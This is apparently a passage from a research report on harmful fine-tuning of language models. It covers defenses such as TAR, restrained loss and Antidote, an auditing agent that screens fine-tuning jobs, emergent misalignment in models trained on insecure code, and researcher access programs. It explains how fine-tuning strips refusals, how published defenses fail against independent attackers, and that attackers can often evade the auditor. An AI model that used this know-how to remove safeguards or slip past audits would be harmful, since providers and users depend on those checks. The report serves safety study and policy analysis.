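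Defenses applied **during customer training** include the restrained loss and mixing safety examples into the customer's data. *Antibody* (2026) lists the mixing method as SafeInstr. Customers can test it themselves by adding safety examples to their own file, as the 2023 team did with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Antidote repairs a model after fine-tuning by scoring its weights for their contribution to harmful answers and removing those that contribute most. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* describes it as restoring alignment with little loss of usefulness. To test that claim, a researcher needs to edit the tuned weights and measure both harm and performance again. Repairs are useful to providers because they don't depend on the training settings the customer chose.

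*Any-Depth Alignment* proposes an inference-time defense that uses the model's internal safety signal to catch a harmful answer while the model is still writing it. In the paper's tests, a simple linear classifier separated harmful from harmless text well using the model's activations. Repeating those tests requires reading the activations.

| Stage | Method | Access needed to test it | Possible with an ordinary fine-tuning API? |
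|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | TAR | Weights and control of safety training | No |
| On submitted data | Content filter | The data and a filter | Yes, but the provider's own settings are hidden |
| During customer training | Restrained loss | Custom loss and the original model's token probabilities | No |
| During customer training | Mixing in safety examples | Supervised fine-tuning | Yes |
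| After training | Antidote | Tuned weights | No |
| At inference | Any-Depth Alignment | Internal activations | No |

Independent testing matters because published defenses tend to look stronger when their creators test them. Hossain and colleagues cite a comparison by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers often report defenses withstanding thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training steps, but that the best ones last only several hundred when other teams attack them.

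The poor results in *TamperBench* may still be too pessimistic for a closed model, because they assume an attacker who has the weights and can try any setting. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 steps and 2% harmful data, and tuned the defense against it, a method called Booster cut the harm score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. A provider that screens data and limits training might face attacks more like that one. Outsiders can't install Booster in a closed model, so it is unknown whether the provider would get a similar benefit. Searching for the strongest attack settings would also be expensive on a commercial service. At $120 per job, the average that Egler's team paid OpenAI, trying 40 configurations would cost $4,800 for a single attack on a single model.

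### Auditing a fine-tuning job

In October 2025, Egler, Schulman and Carlini proposed having an auditing agent, a language model with access to tools, inspect each fine-tuning job before the customer can use the result. The agent receives the training data, the original model and the tuned model. It can read individual examples, request a summary of the whole dataset, query both models, run the 330-request safety test and write code. It can also adapt the test to possible problems it finds in the data. When it has enough evidence, it gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

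The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's API, producing eight harmful models and five trained on harmless datasets. Claude Sonnet 4 then audited each model 20 times with each set of tools. The table shows the share of audits of harmful models that raised an alarm, with the cut-off set so that about 1% of audits of harmless models also did.

| Tools | Detection rate |
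|---|---|
| Questioning both models | 1.4% |
| Standard safety test | 19.4% |
| Reading the training data | 23.1% |
| Full set | 56.2% |

The full set of tools detected harmful fine-tuning in about 90 of the 160 audits where it was present. The 1% false-alarm rate is much less certain because it comes from one false alarm in 100 audits, which covered only five models. Its 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.2% to 5.4%, but the real uncertainty is wider because repeated audits of the same model are not independent. The team also set the cut-off using the same audits it reported results on, which may make the results look better than they should.

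Even if the false positive rate really is 1%, it could burden a provider. If 10 of 10,000 jobs were harmful, the auditor would catch five or six and wrongly flag about 100. Some of those false flags might still be useful, because the auditor sometimes gave high scores to harmless jobs that had slightly weakened the model's safeguards. Ordinary customers don't notice this accidental damage. Egler, Schulman and Carlini accept that attackers could still often evade the auditor and that it is not ready for production.

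All three authors had ties to AI companies. Egler was in the Anthropic Fellows Program and the research training program MATS, which both funded the work. Carlini worked at Anthropic and Schulman at Thinking Machines Lab. The auditor was an Anthropic model, but the audited models belonged to OpenAI, and the paper describes training them only through the fine-tuning API. These ties therefore gave the authors no obvious advantage in accessing them.

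Outsiders could repeat most of the study if they could still train the models. The team released its code, and the auditor doesn't need weights, activations or a custom loss. Thirteen fine-tuning jobs at $120 each come to $1,560. A simple audit cost about $1, although the full set of tools costs more. But OpenAI is ending customer fine-tuning and retiring all three models the team tuned. A group could run the same audit on a tunable Gemini model, but that would be a new experiment.

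Outside researchers would still be unable to study two parts of the problem on their own. The team expects detection to improve if the auditor can also examine the model's internals, which only the provider can allow. Only the provider sees the ordinary jobs customers submit, so nobody else can measure how often the auditor would raise a false alarm in real use.

### What reopening fine-tuning would allow

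If OpenAI let any customer fine-tune its current models, outside researchers could measure how far fine-tuning on harmless data weakens the models' refusals. That measurement may be the most useful one for a business deciding whether to tune a model. Researchers could also test the effect of mixing safety examples into the training data, check content filters against new datasets, and build auditors like Egler's.

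Even if the fine-tuning service reopened, academic researchers still couldn't test most defenses, because they couldn't change the loss, prune the tuned weights, read activations or take part in the safety training. They could try these defenses on open-weight models, but they would have to assume that the results carry over to the closed model. Deeper access to that model would remove the need for this assumption.

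A provider could also meet some of researchers' needs by installing a defense itself and running each training job twice, with the defense on and off. Researchers could then compare the two models and try to break the protected one without seeing the weights. They would need the run without the defense because a low harmful response rate from the protected model alone would be as hard to interpret as GPT-4o mini's was.

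## Open-weight models as substitutes: what carries over

A researcher who can't train a closed model can usually train an open-weight model instead. Most tests of defenses already use these substitutes. Researchers have had success using them to show that a kind of damage exists, but much less success predicting how large it will be in a particular closed model.

### What researchers do with open weights

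Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, studied what published research gains from having a model's weights. They work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. They chose eight families of open models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3, and reviewed the most-cited papers that named one of them in the title or abstract. Of 557 papers, 258 used a model in a way that required its weights. After removing duplicates, the count was 242 of 516.

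Fine-tuning was the most common use, in 67% of those papers. Another 27% examined a model's internals and 27% compressed a model to make it cheaper to run, and many papers did more than one of these. By contrast, Miller and colleagues found 129 papers that used the closed models GPT-4 or Claude 3, all of which prompted the models without fine-tuning them. A separate search found eight papers that fine-tuned a closed model, always GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's service.

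Nearly 90% of the papers that needed weights had an author at an academic institution, about half had one at a company, and about 35% had both. Authors at US organizations contributed to 64% of the papers and authors at Chinese organizations to 38%. Academics publish more of their work than companies do, so these shares are weak evidence of who uses open models overall.

The study covers all kinds of research up to 2024, and for harmful fine-tuning it overstates the need for weights in one respect. It counted some papers as requiring weights because their training data exceeded OpenAI's 512 MB file limit. That limit hardly matters for harmful fine-tuning, where ten examples can be enough. The other reasons Miller and colleagues give, such as training techniques that no API offers, apply in full to this research.

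Open weights also make an experiment repeatable. Nobody can withdraw a model that people have downloaded, so another group can retrain exactly the same snapshot years later. Casper and colleagues treat this permanence as a danger, pointing out that OpenAI could undo its April 2025 update of GPT-4o after outsiders found the model excessively flattering, but could not have recalled its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the same way.

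Inspecting a model's internals lets researchers find where a behavior comes from. In one of the papers Miller and colleagues reviewed, researchers edited single layers of a model and found that small changes to one particular layer could produce unaligned answers about biotechnology and finance. In another, a team from Singapore located the layers in Llama-2 and Mistral models that mattered most for safety, and edited those layers to help the models resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards).

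None of the eight model families came with its initial training data, so a researcher can see how Llama-3 refuses but can't trace the refusals to the text that shaped them. OLMo and BLOOM allow that kind of study because their training data is public and documented.

### How far behind the substitutes are

The best open-weight models are fairly close to the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch measures capability with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The average gap was 8 ECI points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

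*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't train toward. The four-month estimate is generous because it counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5% of statistical resamples. If the open model's score has to be higher outright, the lag is six months. According to the analysis, part of the longer lag on private benchmarks may come from testing open models through outside hosting companies, which don't always run them as well as the models' developers do.

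The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from October 2026 that open models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity, where the leading open model is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. If all these estimates still hold in December, a researcher using the best open model has roughly the capabilities that the best closed models offered at some point between February and August.

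Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is among the strongest open-weight models. In a November 2026 ranking by the Chinese benchmark SuperCLUE, reported in HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲*, it scored 61.46, the highest of any open model tested. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 58.95 and GLM-5.3 scored 50.66. Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon led overall with 73.62. The gap can disappear on narrower tests. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark. The French company Mistral has also released the weights of its Large 4 model.

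Research on harmful fine-tuning mostly uses models much weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Among the 2026 papers, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues studied refusals in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a Mistral model, and Hossain and colleagues got their best result for a defense on Qwen3-8B. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* used a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, from December 2024. These papers are examples rather than a count of the field. The table gives scores from Epoch's May 2026 data for these models or close relatives, with some closed models for comparison.

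| Model | Weights | ECI score | Connection to fine-tuning research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Closed | 159.4 | No known public offer to train it |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Closed | 156.3 | Google Cloud customers can train it |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 151.6 | Highest-scoring open model in the May data |
| GPT-4.1 | Closed | 137.6 | Emergent misalignment; existing OpenAI customers can train it until January |
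| GPT-4o (November 2024) | Closed | 129.4 | A version of the model in which researchers found emergent misalignment |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 127.5 | Emergent misalignment |
| GPT-4o mini | Closed | 127.0 | Appeared safer after harmless training |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open | 115.5 | Successor to the Llama-3-8B used by Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues |
| Llama 2 13B | Open | 105.3 | Larger relative of the Llama-2-7B in the 2023 and 2024 studies |

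Kimi K2.6 was 7.8 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, while Llama 3.1 8B was 43.8 points behind, more than five times as far. So most of the gap between a typical substitute and the frontier comes from researchers' choice of small, old models. They choose these models because small ones are cheap to train repeatedly, and using the same ones as earlier papers makes results comparable. Most of the open models in the CSET study had between 7 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), few enough to run on one or a few graphics processors.

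Kimi K2.6 also scored well above GPT-4.1, the best model that OpenAI's remaining fine-tuning customers can train. For studying how capable models respond to fine-tuning, a strong open model is now a better choice than any model OpenAI offers for fine-tuning. Gemini 3.5 Flash is a stronger reason to use closed models, because Google lets customers train it and it scored higher than any open model did in May.

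### Does the effect appear?

When a finding comes from an open-weight model, it helps to ask separately whether the effect appears in the closed model, whether it is as large, and whether a defense that worked on the open-weight model also works on the closed one.

For the loss of refusals after training on harmful examples, the answer to the first question was yes for both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

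Research on emergent misalignment moved in the opposite direction, from a closed model to open ones. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o and several Qwen and Mistral models on the same insecure code. Of the open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct behaved most like GPT-4o, but the effect was weaker and its answers were often incoherent. From these results, one could reasonably have suspected that the effect was fragile outside OpenAI's models or required a large model.

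Turner, Soligo and colleagues tested this in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). A model organism here is a model that researchers deliberately give a flaw so that they can study that flaw. They replaced the insecure code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, including one with only 0.5 billion parameters, all became broadly misaligned. This is good evidence that the effect occurs in language models generally and does not depend on how OpenAI trains its models.

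The researchers also trained an adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, such an adapter has only 8,192 trainable numbers. With so few numbers changing, they could track what the adapter learned, and they found a point in training where it shifted abruptly, with a matching shift in the model's behavior. This kind of experiment requires frequent checkpoints and access to the adapter itself, but OpenAI gives its customers only three checkpoints and no access to the adapter.

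Open models seem to be less reliable substitutes when the fine-tuning data is harmless. A researcher who relied on Fraser and colleagues' open models would have wrongly predicted the direction of the effect a GPT-4o mini customer would see, though hidden safeguards at OpenAI may explain the difference.

### Is it as large?

The 2023 study of GPT-3.5 Turbo allows a direct comparison of size, because the team trained the closed model and Llama-2-7b-Chat on the same datasets and tested them with the same requests. The simplest measure is the ratio of the two increases in the harmful response rate:

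T = (c_after − c_before) / (o_after − o_before)

Here c is the rate for the closed model and o is the rate for the open one. If T is 1, the substitute predicted the increase exactly. If T is above 1, the substitute underestimated the damage, and if T is below zero, it predicted a change in the wrong direction.

| Training data | Rise in GPT-3.5 Turbo | Rise in Llama-2-7b-Chat | T |
|---|---|---|---|
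| 10 harmful examples | 87.0 points | 49.7 points | 1.75 |
| 50 harmful examples | 85.2 points | 80.0 points | 1.07 |
| 100 harmful examples | 90.0 points | 79.7 points | 1.13 |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 26.3 points | 15.8 points | 1.66 |
| Dolly (harmless) | 19.4 points | 11.5 points | 1.69 |

After 50 or 100 harmful examples, Llama's results were close to the closed model's, but both models were by then answering at least 80% of requests, so their results could not differ much. After training on harmless data, which did moderate damage, the share of requests answered rose about 40% less in Llama than in the closed model. Chance in the choice of test requests is unlikely to explain this, since with 330 requests the 10.5-point difference on Alpaca has an approximate 95% interval of 4 to 17 points. The cause is less clear, because OpenAI's hidden training settings may account for some or all of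 the difference.

So the open-weight model was a poor substitute for studying harmless fine-tuning, the case that matters most to an ordinary business. For GPT-4o mini, T was negative on both datasets, at least as far as outsiders could measure it.

The size of emergent misalignment varies even more. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 20% of the selected questions. Turner and colleagues reported 6% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, with only 67% of its answers coherent. When they trained general-purpose Qwen models on their own datasets, up to 40% of answers were misaligned and 99% were coherent. In a later study, Llama-3.3-70B gave misaligned answers at almost the same rate.

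A low rate in one open model is therefore weak evidence about a closed one. If Turner's group had stopped at 6%, the natural conclusion would have been that open models are much less susceptible than GPT-4o, but better data removed that difference. The reported 50% for GPT-4.1 might mean that more capable models are more susceptible, or only that training on insecure code affects OpenAI's models more than Qwen's. Training a strong and a weak open model from the same family on several datasets would help separate these explanations without requiring a closed model.

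### Does the defense still work?

Defenses have had the least testing on closed models, because outsiders can rarely install one. In *TamperBench*, the defense TAR helped slightly on one open model and not at all on two others. Because its benefit didn't carry over even to other open models, there is little reason to expect it to work on GPT-6.

The restrained loss did better, preserving most refusals in both a Llama model and a Gemma model. Success in two model families from different developers is better evidence than success in one, but both models are small and, unlike current frontier models, neither reasons at length before answering. The restraint protects the first five tokens of the answer. In a model that reasons first, the reasoning may determine whether it refuses, and it is an open question which tokens a provider would then need to protect. Researchers could study this in open-weight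 reasoning models without any developer's permission.

A defense that fails on an open model might still work on a commercial service that restricts fine-tuning. Researchers could imitate these restrictions, as Hossain and colleagues partly did, but they would have to guess the provider's limits.

Researchers can now test one defense on both open and closed models. They could add safety examples to a harmless dataset, train an open model and Gemini 3.5 Flash on it, and compare how many refusals each retains. Similar results would give some reason to trust the open model's results for a Gemini 4 model that nobody outside Google can train. But T ranged from 1.07 to 1.75 within a single pair of models, so a match on one dataset might not hold on the next.

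### What an open-weight model cannot represent

Casper and colleagues write that developers of frontier closed models usually reduce risk by combining safety training with content classifiers and enforcement of their usage policies. An open-weight substitute can reproduce only some of these measures.

Researchers can imitate data screening by running a moderation model over the training file before fine-tuning, and they can filter an open model's answers. This can teach them how screening and filtering work in general, but not what OpenAI's or Google's versions would catch, because the providers don't publish their thresholds and can change them at any time.

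Researchers cannot imitate safety training that a developer has never described. Two models may refuse the same 98% of harmful requests but have learned to do so by different methods, and the method seems to affect how well the refusals survive fine-tuning. In experiments by Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, even the wording of refusals made a difference. A closed model with unknown safety training might therefore be considerably more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than any open-weight substitute, or less resistant.

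Researchers also can't use open models to study capabilities that no open model has yet. If a frontier model can plan a cyberattack that Kimi K3.1 Pro cannot, fine-tuning Kimi won't show how much the frontier model would help with that attack once its refusals were gone. The gap between open and closed models may be wider than benchmarks show, since Epoch AI notes that leading closed developers don't always release their most capable models, and the comparisons leave out models that outsiders can't use.

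The closest matches between open and closed models come from developers that release both. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and GPT-5 two days later. Their ECI scores are 140.8 and 150.0, a gap about as large as the general one between open models and the frontier. Models from one company may share training methods, which could make gpt-oss a better substitute for GPT-5 than a Qwen model of equal ability. Outsiders can't tell how much better, because they don't know what the two models have in common.

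People who think open-weight models are adequate substitutes usually argue that the same mechanisms operate in open and closed models. Researchers worked out shallow alignment on open-weight models, and the internal patterns behind emergent misalignment in GPT-4o have counterparts in open models, so at least one explanation has held for both. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) applies similar reasoning to policy. Because fine-tuning removed the safeguards of both Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gomes concludes that restricting the release of open weights leaves the underlying vulnerability in place.

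The opposing view is that regulators and customers need to know how a deployed system behaves, including its model, screening, hidden training settings and filters. Open-weight substitutes have predicted this poorly for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. Overestimating the risk can mislead as badly as underestimating it, for example by persuading a school to avoid a fine-tuned model that would have been safe.

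Both views are right about their own question, but problems arise when researchers answer one question and draw conclusions about the other. A study of Llama-3-8B can support the claim that harmless training can weaken refusals, but not that it does so in commercial models generally, though a reader might easily take it that way. The disagreement would matter less if researchers used stronger open models, because a doubtful result could at least not be blamed on the model's age or size.

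Open-weight models are also worth studying for their own sake. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. It matters in practice how well such a model's refusals survive training, even if the results don't apply to Gemini or GPT-6.

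### Hosted training for open models

Training a model the size of Kimi requires far more hardware than most university groups have, which is partly why they keep using small models. A hosted training service runs the computation on its own machines while the researcher controls the experiment from an ordinary computer. Thinking Machines Lab launched one called Tinker in October 2025.

Tinker gives customers more control than a fine-tuning API does, because they write the training loop themselves instead of uploading a file and waiting. Their program sends a batch of examples, and the service calculates how the weights should change. The program controls when to apply the change, save a checkpoint or sample answers. Customers can supply their own loss function, so they could test something like the restrained loss without owning a graphics processor. The service trains low-rank adapters instead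 of all the weights, so researchers can't use it to study full fine-tuning.

Customers can also download the adapters they train, so a tuned model is not lost when the provider retires it, as it would be with a closed service. Anyone with the original open weights and enough hardware can attach the adapter, repeat the measurements and read the internal activations.

The service began with Llama and Qwen models. In December 2025 it dropped its waiting list and added Kimi K2 Thinking, which has about a trillion parameters. That model scores 145.6 in Epoch's data, 30 points above Llama 3.1 8B and less than 5 below GPT-5. A group previously limited to 8-billion-parameter models could therefore run the same experiment on a model much closer to the frontier.

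Thinking Machines announced grants for researchers and teachers in late October 2025. Research grants started at $5,000 in credits, and teachers could get $250 per student. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, was among the service's first users and trained a Qwen model on tasks about keeping AI systems under control.

Researchers who train an open-weight model on another company's machines are again subject to a provider's rules. At launch, Thinking Machines vetted applicants and planned to add automated checks for misuse. A study that trains a model to answer harmful requests looks much like the misuse those checks are meant to catch, and a company can refuse to help with the training even if anyone can download the weights. Researchers would be wise to describe the experiment to the provider and get written permission before uploading harmful data. If the provider refuses, they can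 still run the study on rented or university hardware, perhaps with a smaller model, a fallback that nobody outside OpenAI has for GPT-6.

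## Researcher access programs and proposals for a research interface

A researcher who cannot buy fine-tuning for a closed model can only ask the developer for it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all run programs for outside researchers, but these mainly give away credits for services that any customer can buy. None of these programs is known to let researchers fine-tune a model that other customers can't, or to exempt them from data screening. Since 2023, several groups have proposed a research API, which would give vetted researchers deeper access to a closed model without handing over its weights.

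### Credits from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offers up to $1,000 in credits, valid for a year, for research on responsible deployment, reducing risks and AI's effects on society. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants need an active affiliation with a university or other research organization, and nonprofits that do research can also apply. Unaffiliated researchers therefore appear to be excluded. OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December, and credits usually arrive four to six weeks after a review ends. Someone who applies in early April may have to wait until August for credits.

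The credits work with any of OpenAI's publicly available models, and the terms don't mention fine-tuning. A grant can presumably pay for fine-tuning if the researcher's account still allows it, but nothing suggests that a grant lets an organization fine-tune if OpenAI has blocked it from doing so. Credits from the December 2026 review will probably arrive in January, and OpenAI accepts new fine-tuning jobs only until 6 January.

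Some of the questions OpenAI invites researchers to study need more access than the program provides. One is how models work internally, which researchers can study only very indirectly through prompts. OpenAI also asks researchers to read its sharing and publication policy before applying, and holds them to the same usage policies as other customers. Researchers whose accounts it suspends have to appeal through the ordinary help center.

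Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program supports work on AI safety and alignment that the company considers high priority, normally with $1,000 in credits. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) rules out fine-tuning through the program and refers researchers to Amazon Bedrock, where the only tunable Claude model dates from 2024. Participation doesn't exempt researchers from the usage policy, so sending hundreds of harmful test requests may trigger Anthropic's standard enforcement, even if program credits paid for them. Researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that employee to seek an exemption for them. Others who study jailbreaks can apply to a bug bounty program.

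Anthropic reviews applications on the first Monday of each month. It receives thousands a month and doesn't reply to those it rejects, so unsuccessful applicants can't tell whether the topic, the method or the competition was the reason. Previously, under the terms in Anthropic's *How can I access the Claude API for alignment research purposes?*, researchers emailed a few sentences about their plans and could expect a reply within a few business days. In special cases, Anthropic now gives researchers paid access to retired models, which helps them repeat old prompting experiments.

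Anthropic's AI for Science Program offers more credits, up to $20,000 over six months, but they are for scientists who use Claude in their own work, mainly in biology. Anthropic screens the proposals for biosecurity risks. This program doesn't offer fine-tuning or an exemption from the usage policy either.

Google has two relevant programs, but only one could plausibly pay for fine-tuning. The Gemini Academic Program gives credits for the Gemini API, which has had no tunable model since May 2025. Google limits the program to people at academic institutions and reserves the right to remove their access and credits at its discretion (*Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research*). The program was still open in June 2026, according to a copy of Google's documentation on Tech Dev Notes (2026).

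Google's other program gives credits for Google Cloud, the platform where customers can tune Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to Google's *Application guidelines*, researchers submit a proposal and a cost estimate, and usually get a decision in six to eight weeks. As of May 2024, Google accepted faculty members, postdoctoral researchers and PhD students in certain countries, with a limit of $1,000 for PhD students. If the credits cover Gemini fine-tuning, which researchers would need to confirm, this is the only program of the five that could pay for training a recent closed model.

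| Program | Who can apply | Credits | Review | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Researchers at universities, research organizations and nonprofits | Up to $1,000 | Every three months | Not mentioned, and closed to new customers |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Researchers on priority safety topics | $1,000, rarely more | Monthly | No |
| Anthropic AI for Science | Researchers in academia and nonprofits | Up to $20,000 | Monthly | No |
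| Gemini Academic Program | Academic researchers | At Google's discretion | Monthly | Not available on the Gemini API |
| Google Cloud research credits | Faculty, postdoctoral researchers and PhD students in certain countries | Up to $1,000 for PhD students | Six to eight weeks | Possibly, through Google Cloud |

Grant size is not the main obstacle for small studies. A $1,000 grant would have covered a full version of the GPT-4o mini experiment, with repeated runs and controls, and left some money for testing, if the researchers had been allowed to train the model.

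### Fellowships, evaluation contracts and cyber access

The Anthropic Fellows Program pays people to do safety research for four months with a mentor from the company. Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* (2026) reports a stipend of $3,850 a week in the United States and about $15,000 a month for computing. Anthropic originally planned to take 10 to 15 fellows. Fellows mainly work with open-weight models and public APIs, according to Anthropic, so the fellowship doesn't normally give them deeper access to Claude. Egler's team, which built an auditor for fine-tuning jobs with the program's support, fine-tuned OpenAI's models.

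Contracted evaluators can get access that academics can't obtain by applying for credits. Anthropic reserves nonpublic models for a very small number of partners that test them before release. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have given British and American government institutes several versions of their safety classifiers, along with details of how the safeguards work and where they had failed. These evaluators usually study the risks of one release.

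OpenAI has also created a separate route for cybersecurity. Its Daybreak program, which began in May 2026, removes many of the filters that stop its commercial models from answering cybersecurity requests. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reported that OpenAI added two new tiers on 10 August and announced stronger measures to keep unauthorized users out. Three weeks later, OpenAI said that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features of its new model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated "Critical" for cyber capability. A security researcher who gained access to less filtered models in August might therefore have been unable to use the next model's strongest features in September.

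These restrictions cover what people can use a model to do and don't affect whether researchers may fine-tune it. They are still a relevant precedent, because OpenAI lifts filters for people it has vetted while continuing to hold them to its rules. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* forbids participants to create malware or carry out unauthorized tests, and commits $10 million in credits to teams working on defense. A similar program for research on harmful fine-tuning could relax data screening for approved studies, but no developer is known to run one.

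### What has changed since 2024

*AI labs can boost external safety research* lists what each developer offered outside safety researchers in 2024. The table compares that list with what the developers offered in late 2026.

| Developer | Listed in 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, experimental fine-tuning of GPT-4, and early access to GPT-4 for a few safety researchers | Customer fine-tuning ends in January 2027 |
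| Anthropic | Credits of $1,000 or sometimes more, mentoring, support for evaluation tools, and fine-tuning for one named person | Similar credits and a fellowship, but no fine-tuning through its own API |
| Google DeepMind | Gemma's weights and tools for studying its internals, materials for evaluations, and no fine-tuning of frontier models | Google Cloud customers can tune several Gemini models, but not Gemini 4 as of 23 November |
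| Meta | Llama's weights | Researchers still train Llama models |
| Microsoft | Nothing | Fine-tuning of some older OpenAI models for its cloud customers |

Two of the 2024 entries leave out fine-tuning that was already available. Microsoft opened a public preview of GPT-4 fine-tuning in May 2024, and Amazon began a preview for Claude 3 Haiku that July. The list may omit them because it covers help for safety researchers, and both were commercial services from cloud companies.

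Access to fine-tuning has since worsened at OpenAI and improved at Google. Both changes came from decisions about ordinary customers and had little to do with the researcher programs.

### The access that researchers asked for

In 2023, Bucknall and Trager tried to identify the minimum access outsiders need to do useful safety research. They sorted access into five categories: sampling a model's answers, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying those internals, and receiving related information or materials. The last category includes training data, checkpoints and model families (sets of related models that differ in a known way, such as size or amount of safety training).

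Thirty of the 66 papers in the sample came from a search of publications by Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture, and the other 36 cited those papers. The table shows how the researchers accessed the models they studied.

| Research area | Internal access | API | Open models | More than one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 19 |
| Evaluation | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
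| Interpretability | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 25 |
| Robustness | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| All papers | 32 | 6 | 22 | 6 | 66 |

Five of the six papers that relied on an API alone were evaluations, which usually require only prompting. Almost 75% of the alignment papers involved fine-tuning. These counts are consistent with poor APIs having kept alignment researchers away, but they don't prove it, since the sample favors company researchers with internal access.

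Of the twelve researchers interviewed, six worked on alignment, four on evaluations and two on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Several said that prompting was still enough for many evaluations, although a PhD student complained that running enough tests for statistically significant results was expensive. Seven mentioned abilities that appear only in larger models. The open models of the time were often too weak for research on those abilities.

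Open models did not solve the problem for the interviewee whose project depended on fine-tuning, because the largest ones were too expensive and complicated to train. Hosted services such as Tinker have since made this easier, so the researcher might now be able to do the project on an open model, though not on a closed one.

Interpretability researchers wanted the most access. One said they would "need everything", including full access to the model's code. Interviewees disagreed about whether a developer could let outsiders run experiments on a model's internals without showing them the underlying numbers. One thought some existing methods could work that way, while another expected those methods to reveal a great deal about the model's architecture.

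From these findings, Bucknall and Trager recommended a research API with five features beyond ordinary prompting. The table applies each one to harmful fine-tuning.

| Feature | What it would allow |
|---|---|
| Information about the model and its training | Checking whether a result might come from the developer's safety training |
| Token probabilities and a choice of sampling methods | Measuring how likely the model was to refuse, as well as whether it did |
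| Stable access to older versions | Repeating an experiment after a newer model comes out |
| Fine-tuning with a documented method | Comparing the effect of the same data on several models |
| Model families | Comparing a model with versions that had less safety training |

The interface would offer at least supervised fine-tuning, and trusted researchers who could show a need would get more flexible methods. These might include a custom loss, which would let outside researchers test the restrained loss on a closed model. They could also measure how deep the model's alignment goes if the developer included the base model in the family and reported probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

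The proposal leaves out reading or changing the model's internals, because Bucknall and Trager considered this access too sensitive and the methods for using it still immature. Outsiders therefore couldn't use the interface to test Any-Depth Alignment or to look for the patterns behind emergent misalignment in a closed model. Research on both has advanced considerably since 2023, so the case for including activations is stronger now.

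### Later proposals

*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, examined the programs of six developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection. It reported that many developers' APIs offered fine-tuning, but that researchers mostly lacked access to base models, model families and filters. OpenAI's withdrawal has since reduced the availability of fine-tuning.

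They made seven recommendations to companies, including subsidized credits, faster appeals for suspended researchers, stable model versions and deeper access. The eighth, for policymakers, was to create an access program run by an independent intermediary. They thought the more ambitious changes would probably need new policy, because voluntary programs had been inconsistent and often inadequate.

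Charnock and colleagues wrote their January 2026 paper for evaluators who test models for dangerous capabilities, but the three levels of access they proposed would also let researchers answer several open questions about harmful fine-tuning.

| Level | Access added | What it would reveal about harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Filters that evaluators can switch off, checkpoints, and versions without safety training | Whether a low harmful response rate comes from the model or its filters |
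| AL2 | Fine-tuning without data filters, token probabilities, and the filters' responses | How much damage harmful training data can do |
| AL3 | Custom loss, activations, gradients and direct access to the filters | Whether a published defense works on the closed model |

They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for leading companies today. AL3 is more speculative, because outside evaluators had not yet tried this depth of access on a closed model. They intend the levels to match the three standards of appropriate access in the EU's code of practice, but acknowledge that the code is open to interpretation. The code covers evaluations of a model's risks, so it doesn't give university groups the right to fine-tune models.

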